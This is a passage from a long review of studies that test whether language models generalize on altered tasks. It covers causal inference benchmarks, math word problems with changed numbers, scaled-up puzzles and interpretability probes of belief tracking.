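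These changes remove shortcuts that were in the training questions. Phrases such as "a cause for" and "for D" appeared much more often in invalid statements than in valid ones, so a model could learn to reject a statement from its wording alone. The questions also used only 65 different tokens, and the 200,000 training texts named their variables with the letters A to F, so a model could fit them without learning that other letters work the same way.

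The original test may also have been too easy. Each six-variable list comes with 90 questions, and Jin and colleagues picked test questions at random, so most of the lists in the test probably also appeared in training with other questions. A fine-tuned model could then use what it had memorized about a list. Renaming the variables would make the list harder to match to the version in training.

RoBERTa-Large MNLI kept a good part of its score after renaming. Its F1 stayed above 70 on four of the six kinds of statement and fell to 45 and 29 on the two about indirect causes. The study's conclusion that fine-tuned models fail to generalize is too broad for this model, which must have learned something that didn't depend on the letters used to name the variables.

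These collapses affected an ability that fine-tuning had produced and that was tied to templates. Before fine-tuning, the models had almost no ability on Corr2Cause. The stress tests are therefore good evidence about training on a narrow set of generated questions, but weak evidence about what models learn from ordinary text. GPT-3's trouble with a shuffled alphabet, by contrast, counted against a claim about an ability it had not been fine-tuned for.

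Training on other data can give a less brittle result. Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on questions such as whether X1 causes X3 if X1 causes X2 and X2 causes X3, with randomly generated variable names. The training included no Corr2Cause questions, but the model's F1 on them rose from 18 to 37, which is still not far above 26. Training on a second rule, which relates graphs to independences and seems more relevant, raised F1 only from 18 to 20.

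In another experiment, they trained very small models from scratch. On long, reordered chains of nine variables, a model that had only seen chains with every arrow pointing forward got 61% right, while one that had also seen chains with some arrows reversed got 76%. The more varied examples made it harder for the model to rely on a template.

The training method may also matter. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, used a different task, calculating the size of an effect from a stated graph and some probabilities. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with two kinds of reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers in the right format and supplied no example solutions. The two trained models averaged about 93% on the standard problems and 85.7% on versions reworded by another language model. This loss of about 7 points is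 much smaller than the losses on Corr2Cause, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

### Leading a model through an algorithm

Statisticians have a standard procedure for problems like these, the PC algorithm (named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour). It has four main steps:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Erase the line between any two that are independent, either outright or once other variables are known.
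3. Find every path of two lines whose ends are not connected to each other. If the middle variable was not among those that made the ends independent, point both lines at it.
4. Add an arrow to any remaining line that would otherwise create another meeting of arrows like those in step 3.

In the first case above, step 2 erases the line between A and B and leaves A–C–B. A and B were independent without conditioning on C, so both arrows point to C. In the second case, step 2 leaves A–B–C. A and C are independent only given B, so step 3 adds no arrows, and the algorithm can't confirm that A causes B.

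*Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) splits this procedure into eight questions. Its method, PC-SubQ, puts the questions to a model one at a time, each with a few worked examples, and copies the answers it needs into later prompts. The last question is whether the causal statement holds in the finished graph. The researchers tested PC-SubQ on five models from 2023 and 2024 without further training. Every model got a higher F1 with PC-SubQ than with any of five simpler prompts. PaLM 2's F1 was 64 with PC-SubQ, up from 30 with ordinary worked examples.

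To test robustness, Sgouritsa and colleagues renamed the variables in PaLM 2's worked examples, or paraphrased the prompts, and left the test questions unchanged. Renaming did not lower the score, and paraphrasing lowered it slightly. Jin's study did the reverse, keeping the training examples and changing the test questions. In both studies, the examples a model had learned from no longer matched the questions it had to answer. PaLM 2 handled that mismatch and Jin's fine-tuned models did not, which is evidence against the idea that a language model can only do this task in familiar words. But this evidence comes from one model and doesn't show how PaLM 2 would score on Jin's altered test questions.

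Sgouritsa and colleagues also report nearly 100% accuracy on questions with two to four variables and lower accuracy on those with five or six. However, rejecting every statement with two to four variables would have been about as accurate, because all the test statements with two or four variables were invalid, as were nearly all of those with three.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models need less guidance. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 a single prompt that named the PC algorithm, briefly listed its steps and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Both scored about as well as PaLM 2 had with eight questions and worked examples. Splitting the work into four prompts raised the scores further. In *Structured Thinking Matters*, Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025) had less success with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They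 first asked it the plain question and told it to answer only "Yes" or "No". They then had it draw up a graph of which variables were correlated or independent before answering.

| Model | Prompt | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accept every statement | 26 |
| GPT-4 | Plain question | 29.1 |
| PaLM 2 | Eight questions with worked examples | 64 |
| Qwen3-32B | Plain question | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Write down a graph first | 48.3 |
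| DeepSeek-R1 | One prompt listing the steps | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Four prompts | 79.8 |
| o3-mini | One prompt listing the steps | 66.3 |
| o3-mini | Four prompts | 83.8 |

The four prompts showed where the models went wrong. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 erased the right lines essentially every time and almost always found the places where arrows meet. They made more mistakes when adding the remaining arrows, and the most when judging the causal statement against the finished graph, where o3-mini's F1 was 84 and DeepSeek-R1's was 80. Inferring structure from independences was therefore not the main obstacle.

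Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar also compared Llama 3.3 70B with a reasoning model built from it. On about 100 problems where Llama had drawn at least one line wrongly, the reasoning model drew every line correctly. A single statement of independence is enough to erase the line between a pair, but Llama often kept the line unless the list contained several such statements about that pair. The reasoning model went back over each pair repeatedly, in 66 small steps on average. Since the two share the same underlying model, the additional training probably explains the difference.

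A more recent study, *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026), reports much lower F1 scores of 34.2 for GLM-5.1 and 32.8 for Qwen3-30B, both with thinking switched on and no outside help. It also offers a proof that fine-tuning and worked examples can't reliably separate graphs with nearly identical statistics. However, the study has too many problems to outweigh the earlier one. It describes a test set of 7,524 questions, but that is the size of the five-variable part of the training set, and the real test set has 1,162. It treats A → B → C and A ← B → C as distinguishable by correlations, which the second case above shows is wrong. Its extension of the benchmark to 24 variables contains only invalid statements, so a program that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

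Even so, the low scores for plain questions agree with Sun's result for Qwen3-32B. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar don't report how o3-mini does when the prompt doesn't mention the algorithm, so it isn't clear how much of its score of 66.3 is due to the prompt.

### High scores on a related benchmark

Corr2Cause and its answers have been online since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. A related benchmark, CLadder, shows how much that could matter. Jin and other colleagues also released it in 2023, and it asks yes-or-no questions about causes and gives the probabilities needed to answer them. Recent reasoning models regularly score over 90% on it. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier that can't reason about causes, on surface features of the questions, and it got 87% right. For many questions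 about whether a treatment increases the chance of an outcome, comparing the first two probabilities and checking for the word "increase" or "decrease" was enough.

Clarke and colleagues also removed the background conditions and the causal graph from the questions, and the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They think the models most likely learned superficial patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. The small drop is weak evidence for this, because a sensible reader left with two probabilities would compare them too. It mainly shows that the questions seldom require the graph. Better evidence is that models with high scores on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer benchmark with similar questions.

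o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 could have had this kind of exposure to Corr2Cause, but their results don't suggest it. Models that Jin and colleagues fine-tuned on the questions mostly scored above 85, whereas o3-mini scored 66 with a single prompt and improved when it had to work through the steps separately. Running both models on Jin and colleagues' public set of renamed and paraphrased questions would test this directly.

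Renaming has a different effect on CLadder because its variables usually have meaningful names, which *Caliper* (2026) replaces with placeholders. In one question, assigning patients a drug raises the share who take all their assigned drugs from 18% to 59%, while the share with freckles goes from 30% to 29%. Asked whether taking the drugs increases the chance of freckles, Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered no with 99.5% confidence. When "freckles" became X<sub>3</sub> and the other names also became placeholders, it answered yes with 52.7% confidence.

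*Vernier* (2026), which uses the same kind of change, points out that it doesn't alter the causal graph or the right answer. But anybody can guess that drugs don't usually cause freckles, so the original question partly tested common sense. The placeholders removed that help, much as disguised spelling removed the benefit of knowing Finnish. They also made the text harder to follow by turning "the drug treatment" into "the X<sub>1</sub> X<sub>2</sub>". *Caliper* picked this example for its unusually large loss of confidence, so the example illustrates the effect but doesn't show how common it is.

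### Whether following supplied steps counts

PaLM 2 more than doubled its score when the prompts included instructions. The prompts contained no answers to the test questions, so PaLM 2 had to read each list, apply each rule to variables it had not seen arranged that way, and combine the results. It could still do this when the letters in the examples changed. A student who learns the PC algorithm from a textbook and applies it correctly to new problems can solve them, even without having invented the algorithm. By this standard, PaLM 2 had an ability that the fine-tuned models lacked.

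Jin and colleagues wanted to test whether a model can infer what follows from a set of correlations, and much of that task is deciding what to look for. In PC-SubQ, people chose the method, divided it into steps and decided which results to carry forward. The model did only the smaller tasks that remained, some as simple as checking whether a pair of letters appears in a list. The letter-string puzzles that GPT-4 solved with code are better evidence of a model's own ability, because GPT-4 came up with the step of turning letters into positions itself.

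In one of their simpler prompts, Sgouritsa and colleagues only suggested applying the PC algorithm, and every model did worse with it than with PC-SubQ. The models were much better at carrying out the steps than at organizing them. This description is more useful than saying that they can or cannot infer causes, and it explains why GPT-4 looked almost incapable when given only the question.

o3-mini did more of the organizing itself. Given a few lines naming the steps, it worked out the rest and scored 66.3, although splitting the work into four prompts still added 17.5 points. These results don't show whether it would think of a suitable method on its own. A plain Corr2Cause question with unfamiliar letters for the variables, room to reason and no mention of any algorithm would test that.

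## Word problems and puzzles with changed numbers or added sentences

Corr2Cause is hard partly because a model has to find a suitable method. School word problems and classic puzzles mostly lack this difficulty because their methods are familiar. Researchers can change the numbers, add a sentence or make the puzzle bigger, then check whether a model still answers correctly.

For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They gave these to 25 models, with eight solved problems in the prompt. They also made some problems longer. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. The longest version adds another price cut after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the total to $18. Another set of problems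 adds a sentence meant not to affect the answer, such as the one about five small kiwis.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18% |

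Changing the names and numbers in word problems made almost no difference to GPT-4o's score, but Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, lost about 8 points. Adding two more conditions to the problems lowered the small models' scores much further. Mirzadeh and colleagues take these drops as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. But every added condition is another chance to make a mistake, and o1-preview did about as well on the longest problems as on the ordinary ones.

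Whether the smaller losses are statistically significant depends on how the original scores are treated. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the 100 original problems as exact and tested whether its 50 new scores differed from it. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues objected that 100 problems are only a sample. At 87% accuracy, the margin of error on 100 problems is nearly 7 points either way, which is most of what Gemma lost. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant on those assumptions. They reply that anyone who understands a problem should solve it whatever the names are, so a model that solves the original and fails a renamed copy has a weakness even if its average stays the same. Gemma 2 9B did fail renamed copies of problems it had solved, which is good evidence that it was unreliable but doesn't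 show that it had memorized the originals.

### Sentences that might matter

GPT-4o's loss of 32 points on problems with an irrelevant sentence is too large to be due to chance, but it matters whether the added sentences were really irrelevant. In one of Apple's examples, the task is to find what Liam should pay for school supplies at today's prices, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. This is clearly a mistake, because last year's prices don't affect what Liam pays now.

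Another example is less clear. A café sells sourdough loaves for $9 and muffins for $3. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins if we buy ten of each and plan to donate three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, which ignores the donation. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. But the donation is in an "if" clause attached to the question, where problems normally include information the solver should use.

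Someone who understands the story perfectly may still answer $39, because the wording leaves unclear which cost is wanted. The answer shows how the solver read the question, but it isn't evidence that the solver can't tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

The 2026 rerun suggests that ambiguity of this kind caused most of the loss. Its new problems lowered GPT-4o's score by almost as much as Apple's had, but the loss almost disappeared once an auditing model had removed the problems whose added sentence might affect the answer. The rerun used the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024, so progress since then can't explain the difference. One added sentence that passed the audit offers a discount on 50 or more anchors, in a problem about buying fewer than 50. In one that failed, three of Qasim's baskets turn out to be worth two points instead of three, which would change his total.

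The audit has weaknesses. A second auditing model accepted 36% of the problems, while the first accepted 12%, although the losses were close to zero on either set. Strict filtering may have removed irrelevant but tempting sentences, leaving only the easiest to ignore. The new problems may also differ from Apple's unreleased ones.

One of Mirzadeh and colleagues' checks also counts against ambiguity as the whole explanation. They put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with an irrelevant sentence that the solution didn't use. A model that had only misjudged what the questioner wanted should have learned from these to ignore such sentences. Llama 3 8B did no better with the examples, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. Some small models of 2024 therefore probably had trouble ignoring irrelevant facts, but the rerun showed no sign of this in GPT-4o or the two newer Claude models.

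### How many sisters Alice's brother has

Changing the numbers can affect performance on a single problem much more than it does on average. The main test in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) is a two-sentence problem in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. If she has three brothers and six sisters, each brother has seven sisters.

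Nezhurina and colleagues wrote four versions of a word problem with different small numbers and gave each version to GPT-4 60 times with each type of prompt. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. Asking it to think carefully did not remove the difference.

They also kept the first sentence and changed the question, to find out which part of the problem caused the errors. The models reliably worked out how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has and how many girls there are in total. The answer to the last question is also M + 1, so the models could count Alice among the girls. They failed only when they had to count her from her brother's point of view. These results rule out trouble with the arithmetic or with basic family relations.

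The reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better on average, but their scores still varied widely between versions of some of these problems. A later model's success would be hard to interpret because the Alice problem has been public since 2024. When Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Alice problems, it went from solving none to doing well on all the variations.

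### Bigger versions of four puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), another Apple paper, started a much more public dispute. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be enlarged without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

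In River Crossing, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers and stacking blocks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing, it mostly began at three pairs, which need only 11 moves. Near that point, the models started to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had not developed general problem-solving abilities. According to VentureBeat, many readers took the paper as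 proof that such models don't reason at all.

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments were at fault. He credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. His most damaging point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure.

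Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, the full solution fits within a 64,000-token limit for 12 disks but not for 13. When he asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded. He admits that he ran too few trials for a firm result. The test is also easy to pass from memory, since programs for the Tower of Hanoi are a standard textbook exercise.

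Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this. In a revised version, they removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks. They attribute the River Crossing change to a shift in the "puzzle dynamics", which understates the problem, since those puzzles can't be solved. They kept their conclusion because the collapse had begun at smaller sizes.

On the Tower of Hanoi, Shojaee and colleagues have a better argument than Lawsen. A solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the models' accuracy collapsed well before the token limit. He suggests that the models chose to stop early, and some did write that they would stop to keep the answer short. But stopping early would leave a correct, unfinished list of moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal or wrong move with eight disks typically came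 around move 40 of 255.

An independent replication supports each side on a different puzzle. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each time starting from the current position. Each answer was short, but the model's success rate still fell sharply at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly.

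Gemini did much better on River Crossing once the puzzles were solvable. It had little trouble with three pairs in a two-person boat, where the models in Apple's study had mostly failed, and it could solve puzzles with 100 pairs in a four-person boat. The 100-pair puzzles are easier than they sound, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings and never breaks the rule. The number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty, since the hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where this method doesn't work.

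The suddenness of the collapse is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model gets each Tower of Hanoi move right 99% of the time, however many disks there are. It will solve 73% of towers with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and fewer than 1% with nine. A small, constant error rate thus produces a sudden collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues made a similar argument about all-or-nothing scoring in arithmetic. Shojaee and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. This shows that random choices didn't cause the errors, but a model can also make errors that repeat exactly on every run.

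Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, report similar collapses on nine puzzles in models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They expect a model that really reasons to get worse gradually as puzzles get harder, and they treat an abrupt drop as a sign that the model relies on unreliable rules of thumb. But they also give the formula behind the calculation above, which predicts an abrupt drop for any solver that makes occasional mistakes and doesn't correct them.

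VentureBeat's reporter asked how Shojaee and colleagues knew that people wouldn't fail the same way, since the study had no human participants. Many people who know the method would probably make a mistake if they had to write down all 255 moves without looking at the disks. The results are good evidence that reasoning models of 2025 could not carry out a long procedure without error, but much weaker evidence that they could not work out the procedure. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model, could produce long plans for the disguised planning problems.

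### Proofs of old conjectures and mistakes on easy questions

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and of its generalized form for a wider family of functions. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both results with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It is very hard to see how a system that only matched new problems to old solutions could have contributed to the proof.

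*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as an example of what models can now do, and contrasts it with their mistakes on easy questions. Each of the benchmark's 136 groups contains an original question and three close variants. The variants change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, but not the reasoning required. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

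Kelly and colleagues estimated two scores from six tries at every question. One is the chance of a right answer on a single try. The other is the chance that a model answers each of the four questions in a group correctly four times, which takes 16 right answers in a row.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
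| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 86% on the stricter measure. These numbers don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several slightly older models had got wrong. People made mistakes too. Four people tried each original question without tools, and the researchers dropped any question that fewer than three of them solved. On the remaining questions, individuals were right 90.8% of the time. A person with that accuracy and independent errors would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time.

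When one of the top 12 models made mistakes in a group of four questions, they were usually all on one question, and the model solved the other three on every try. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models evidently had most of the ability they needed but failed because of something specific to one question. A benchmark with only one version of each question would have missed many of these failures or made them look like a missing ability.

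About 73% of the wrong answers were visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, which have little to do with the shortcuts that altered tasks are supposed to expose. In about 8%, the model answered the familiar version of a changed question or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the standard solution to a riddle whose key condition was different. GPT-3.5 made the same error with Sam's transparent bag. Such errors still occur, but they make up less than 1% of all answers in the study. The rate must be higher on altered riddles alone, since most of the questions were of other kinds.

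Extra reasoning helped much more on text questions than on visual ones. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its score on the stricter measure fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual questions.

### Typos, spaces and paraphrases

Later models can also be sensitive to changes as small as the double space that altered GPT-3.5's answer about Sam. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the questions in eight existing benchmarks. They added typos or extra spaces, put quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, inserted irrelevant context, or had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. In checks of a sample, 99.8% of the changed questions kept all the information needed to answer them.

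The table shows the average loss in percentage points on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each number is for the most harmful change of its kind, so a typical change caused a smaller loss.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Marks around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
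| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0 |

Paraphrasing changes the wording most, but it reduced performance the least for every model in the table except GPT-5. A model that relied on remembering a benchmark's exact wording should have done worse on paraphrased questions than on questions with a few typos. But Romanou and colleagues point out that paraphrasing by another language model may also make a question easier by putting it in more standard language.

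GPT-5's losses might have been smaller if it had been free to reason at length, although reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly in this respect. Asking it to think step by step raised its accuracy, but its average loss from typos, extra spaces and missing small words only fell from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Each model answered each version only once, so some of the changed answers may reflect the run-to-run variation that Kelly and colleagues measured.

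## What measurements inside the models add

Two models can give the same answers by different methods, and a test can distinguish the methods only if it includes an item on which their answers differ. Li and Webb (2026) created this situation deliberately in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small networks to complete three-token patterns. The third token repeats the first in an ABA pattern ("lamp tree lamp") and the second in an ABB pattern ("lamp tree tree"). The network saw one complete pattern and had to finish another by the same rule. In some training sets, any token could serve as A or B. In others, each token was always A or always B, so a network could identify the rule from the third token without comparing it with the other two.

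Both kinds of network were nearly perfect on new items like those in their training. Li and Webb then changed the network's internal activity at the third token by subtracting the average for one role and adding the average for the other. A network that represents the role should then give the other rule's answer. This happened 98% of the time in networks trained with free roles and almost never in those trained with fixed roles. Altering the task by reversing the roles sometimes revealed the difference too. Networks trained with fixed roles failed this test when the vocabulary had 100 tokens but passed when it was larger, so training with fixed roles didn't always leave a network dependent on the shortcut.

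Outside researchers can do such experiments only on models whose weights they can download. The evidence from inside models therefore comes from Llama, Mistral, Qwen and similar models, while many of the best-known failures on altered tasks were found in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a variable, such as whether a character believes something, from a network's activity. In an intervention, researchers change that activity while the model runs and check whether the answer changes as predicted. Often they copy activity from a run on one item into a run on another.

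A probe without an intervention proves little, because a network's activity contains much information about the text that the model may never use for the answer. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." From the activity at the color words, a probe could tell with 100% accuracy whether a color belonged to the belief or to reality. But the part of that activity that controlled answers about Anna's belief held a color without marking it as believed or real, since changing it had 87–95% of its full effect on answers about reality as well.

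Whether the model named the believed or the true color depended on its activity at the end of the question. Copying in this activity from a sentence about a different object and color made the model switch from one answer to the other in every case, and it never named the color from the other sentence. Interventions can also give misleading results, because a flexible search may find a way to force an answer that the model doesn't normally use. Steele and colleagues therefore also removed the activity they had identified. This reduced OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to zero, while removing random activity of the same kind had almost no effect.

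### Reading and changing a character's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used both methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version, which serves as a true-belief control, but not in the other. The researchers added a statement about the pitcher's contents and trained probes on the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not detect whether Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy.

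They then pushed the activity of the most informative heads in various directions and tested the model on questions about belief.

| Direction of the push | True belief | False belief | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| "Noor believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| "It is not true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| "Noor believes it, but it is not true" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

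Shifting Mistral's activations along the direction found by the probe for Noor's belief made no real difference, even though the probe could detect her belief. Shifting them along the combined direction doubled the false-belief score but somewhat lowered the true-belief score. Mistral also got both versions of a story right much more often, so it was not simply attributing false beliefs to everybody. The results were weaker for a second model, DeepSeek-7B. Its false-belief score rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%.

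Zhu and colleagues also applied the combined direction to other kinds of question. Mistral's false-belief score rose from 30% to 40% when it had to predict what the character would do next. This is some evidence that the direction isn't tied to one question, but they didn't try it on edits like Ullman's. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes related research that did vary the prompts. The models' representations of what is true were fairly stable, but their representations of other people's beliefs shifted with prompt changes that shouldn't matter. In that research, the inconsistency in answers also existed inside the models. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested whether probes for truth still work on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, and it draws a similar conclusion about facts.

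### How a model looks up what a character saw

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tried to trace every step from story to answer in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee". The researchers hypothesize that the model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind and stores the labels together. On this account, the model uses the question to find the label of the right drink, here "second", and then uses that label to look back to the word "coffee".

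To test this, they used another story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the model's activity at the last token of this story's prompt into its run on the original story. When they copied it from a layer after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied activity must have represented something like "the first drink", which is tea in the new story and beer in the original. A model that merely associated Carla or the cup with a drink would not be expected to answer "beer".

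Prakash and colleagues then added sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." Without such a sentence, the right answer to what Bob believes is in the cup is "unknown". When they copied the model's activity at that sentence, in layers 10 to 23, into a story where Bob couldn't see Carla's actions, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. The model therefore used the information about who could see whom. They also found evidence of another lookup that connects this information to the observed character.

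Steele and colleagues tested the same dependence with an edit that should change the answer. In their story, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. The order of events varied at random, so a model couldn't succeed by naming the last color. Swapping which painter Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer about her belief in 99% of cases and Mistral-7B's in 99.5%.

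These results don't necessarily contradict GPT-4's 20% on stories about transparent containers, because the tasks differ at the step that caused the trouble. The stories in both internal studies specify who sees what. In Prakash's stories, all the containers are opaque, and the prompt explains that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe. SCALPEL suggested that GPT-4 had trouble inferring that a character who looks at a transparent container recognizes what is inside, which these stories don't require. To test whether open models fail at the same step, researchers could copy a model's internal activity from a story that says a character recognizes the contents into one that says only that the container is transparent.

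The selection of stories also limits what Prakash's study can show. The model had already answered all 80 cases correctly, and the characters in them are either right or uninformed, never mistaken. The researchers report that the mechanism extends to BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's story and has characters who hold false beliefs.

### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

A mechanism that solves false-belief stories need not be specific to beliefs. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) compared three tasks in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In the first, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and it moves to Juniper Lane either after she leaves or while she watches. In the second, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after the move. In the third, a short Python program either copies a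 list or only gives it a second name, then changes the original. In each task, the model must work out whether a belief, picture or copy is out of date.

Largely the same heads in the middle layers responded to this difference in all three tasks. The correlation between their effects was 0.76 for beliefs and photographs and 0.90 for beliefs and code. The researchers then pushed 22 of these heads in the direction of "out of date" and measured the effect in logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. A difference of 3 logits makes one token about 20 times as likely as another. On belief stories, the direction taken from other belief stories moved the answer by 20.9 logits, the one from photographs by 23.2 and the one from code by 15.6. The belief direction transferred less well to the programs, where it had only 36% of the effect of the code direction.

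This is good evidence that Qwen doesn't answer questions about these stories correctly only by recalling the plot of the Sally–Anne test, because a Python program has no such plot. It also weakens the case for calling the ability theory of mind, since the model seems to use much the same method for a person and a photograph. In people, one brain region responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. But people presumably use general abilities such as memory in these tasks too, and Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen may have mechanisms specific to beliefs that they didn't find.

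Their items include true-belief controls but use only three story templates, one of which is about the food truck. ExploreToM generates stories with more varied sequences of events, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on ExploreToM stories selected to be difficult. They have not tested the same heads on ExploreToM, so it isn't known whether the mechanism fails on such stories or works properly but isn't enough to produce the right answer.

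### Rules made of arbitrary tokens

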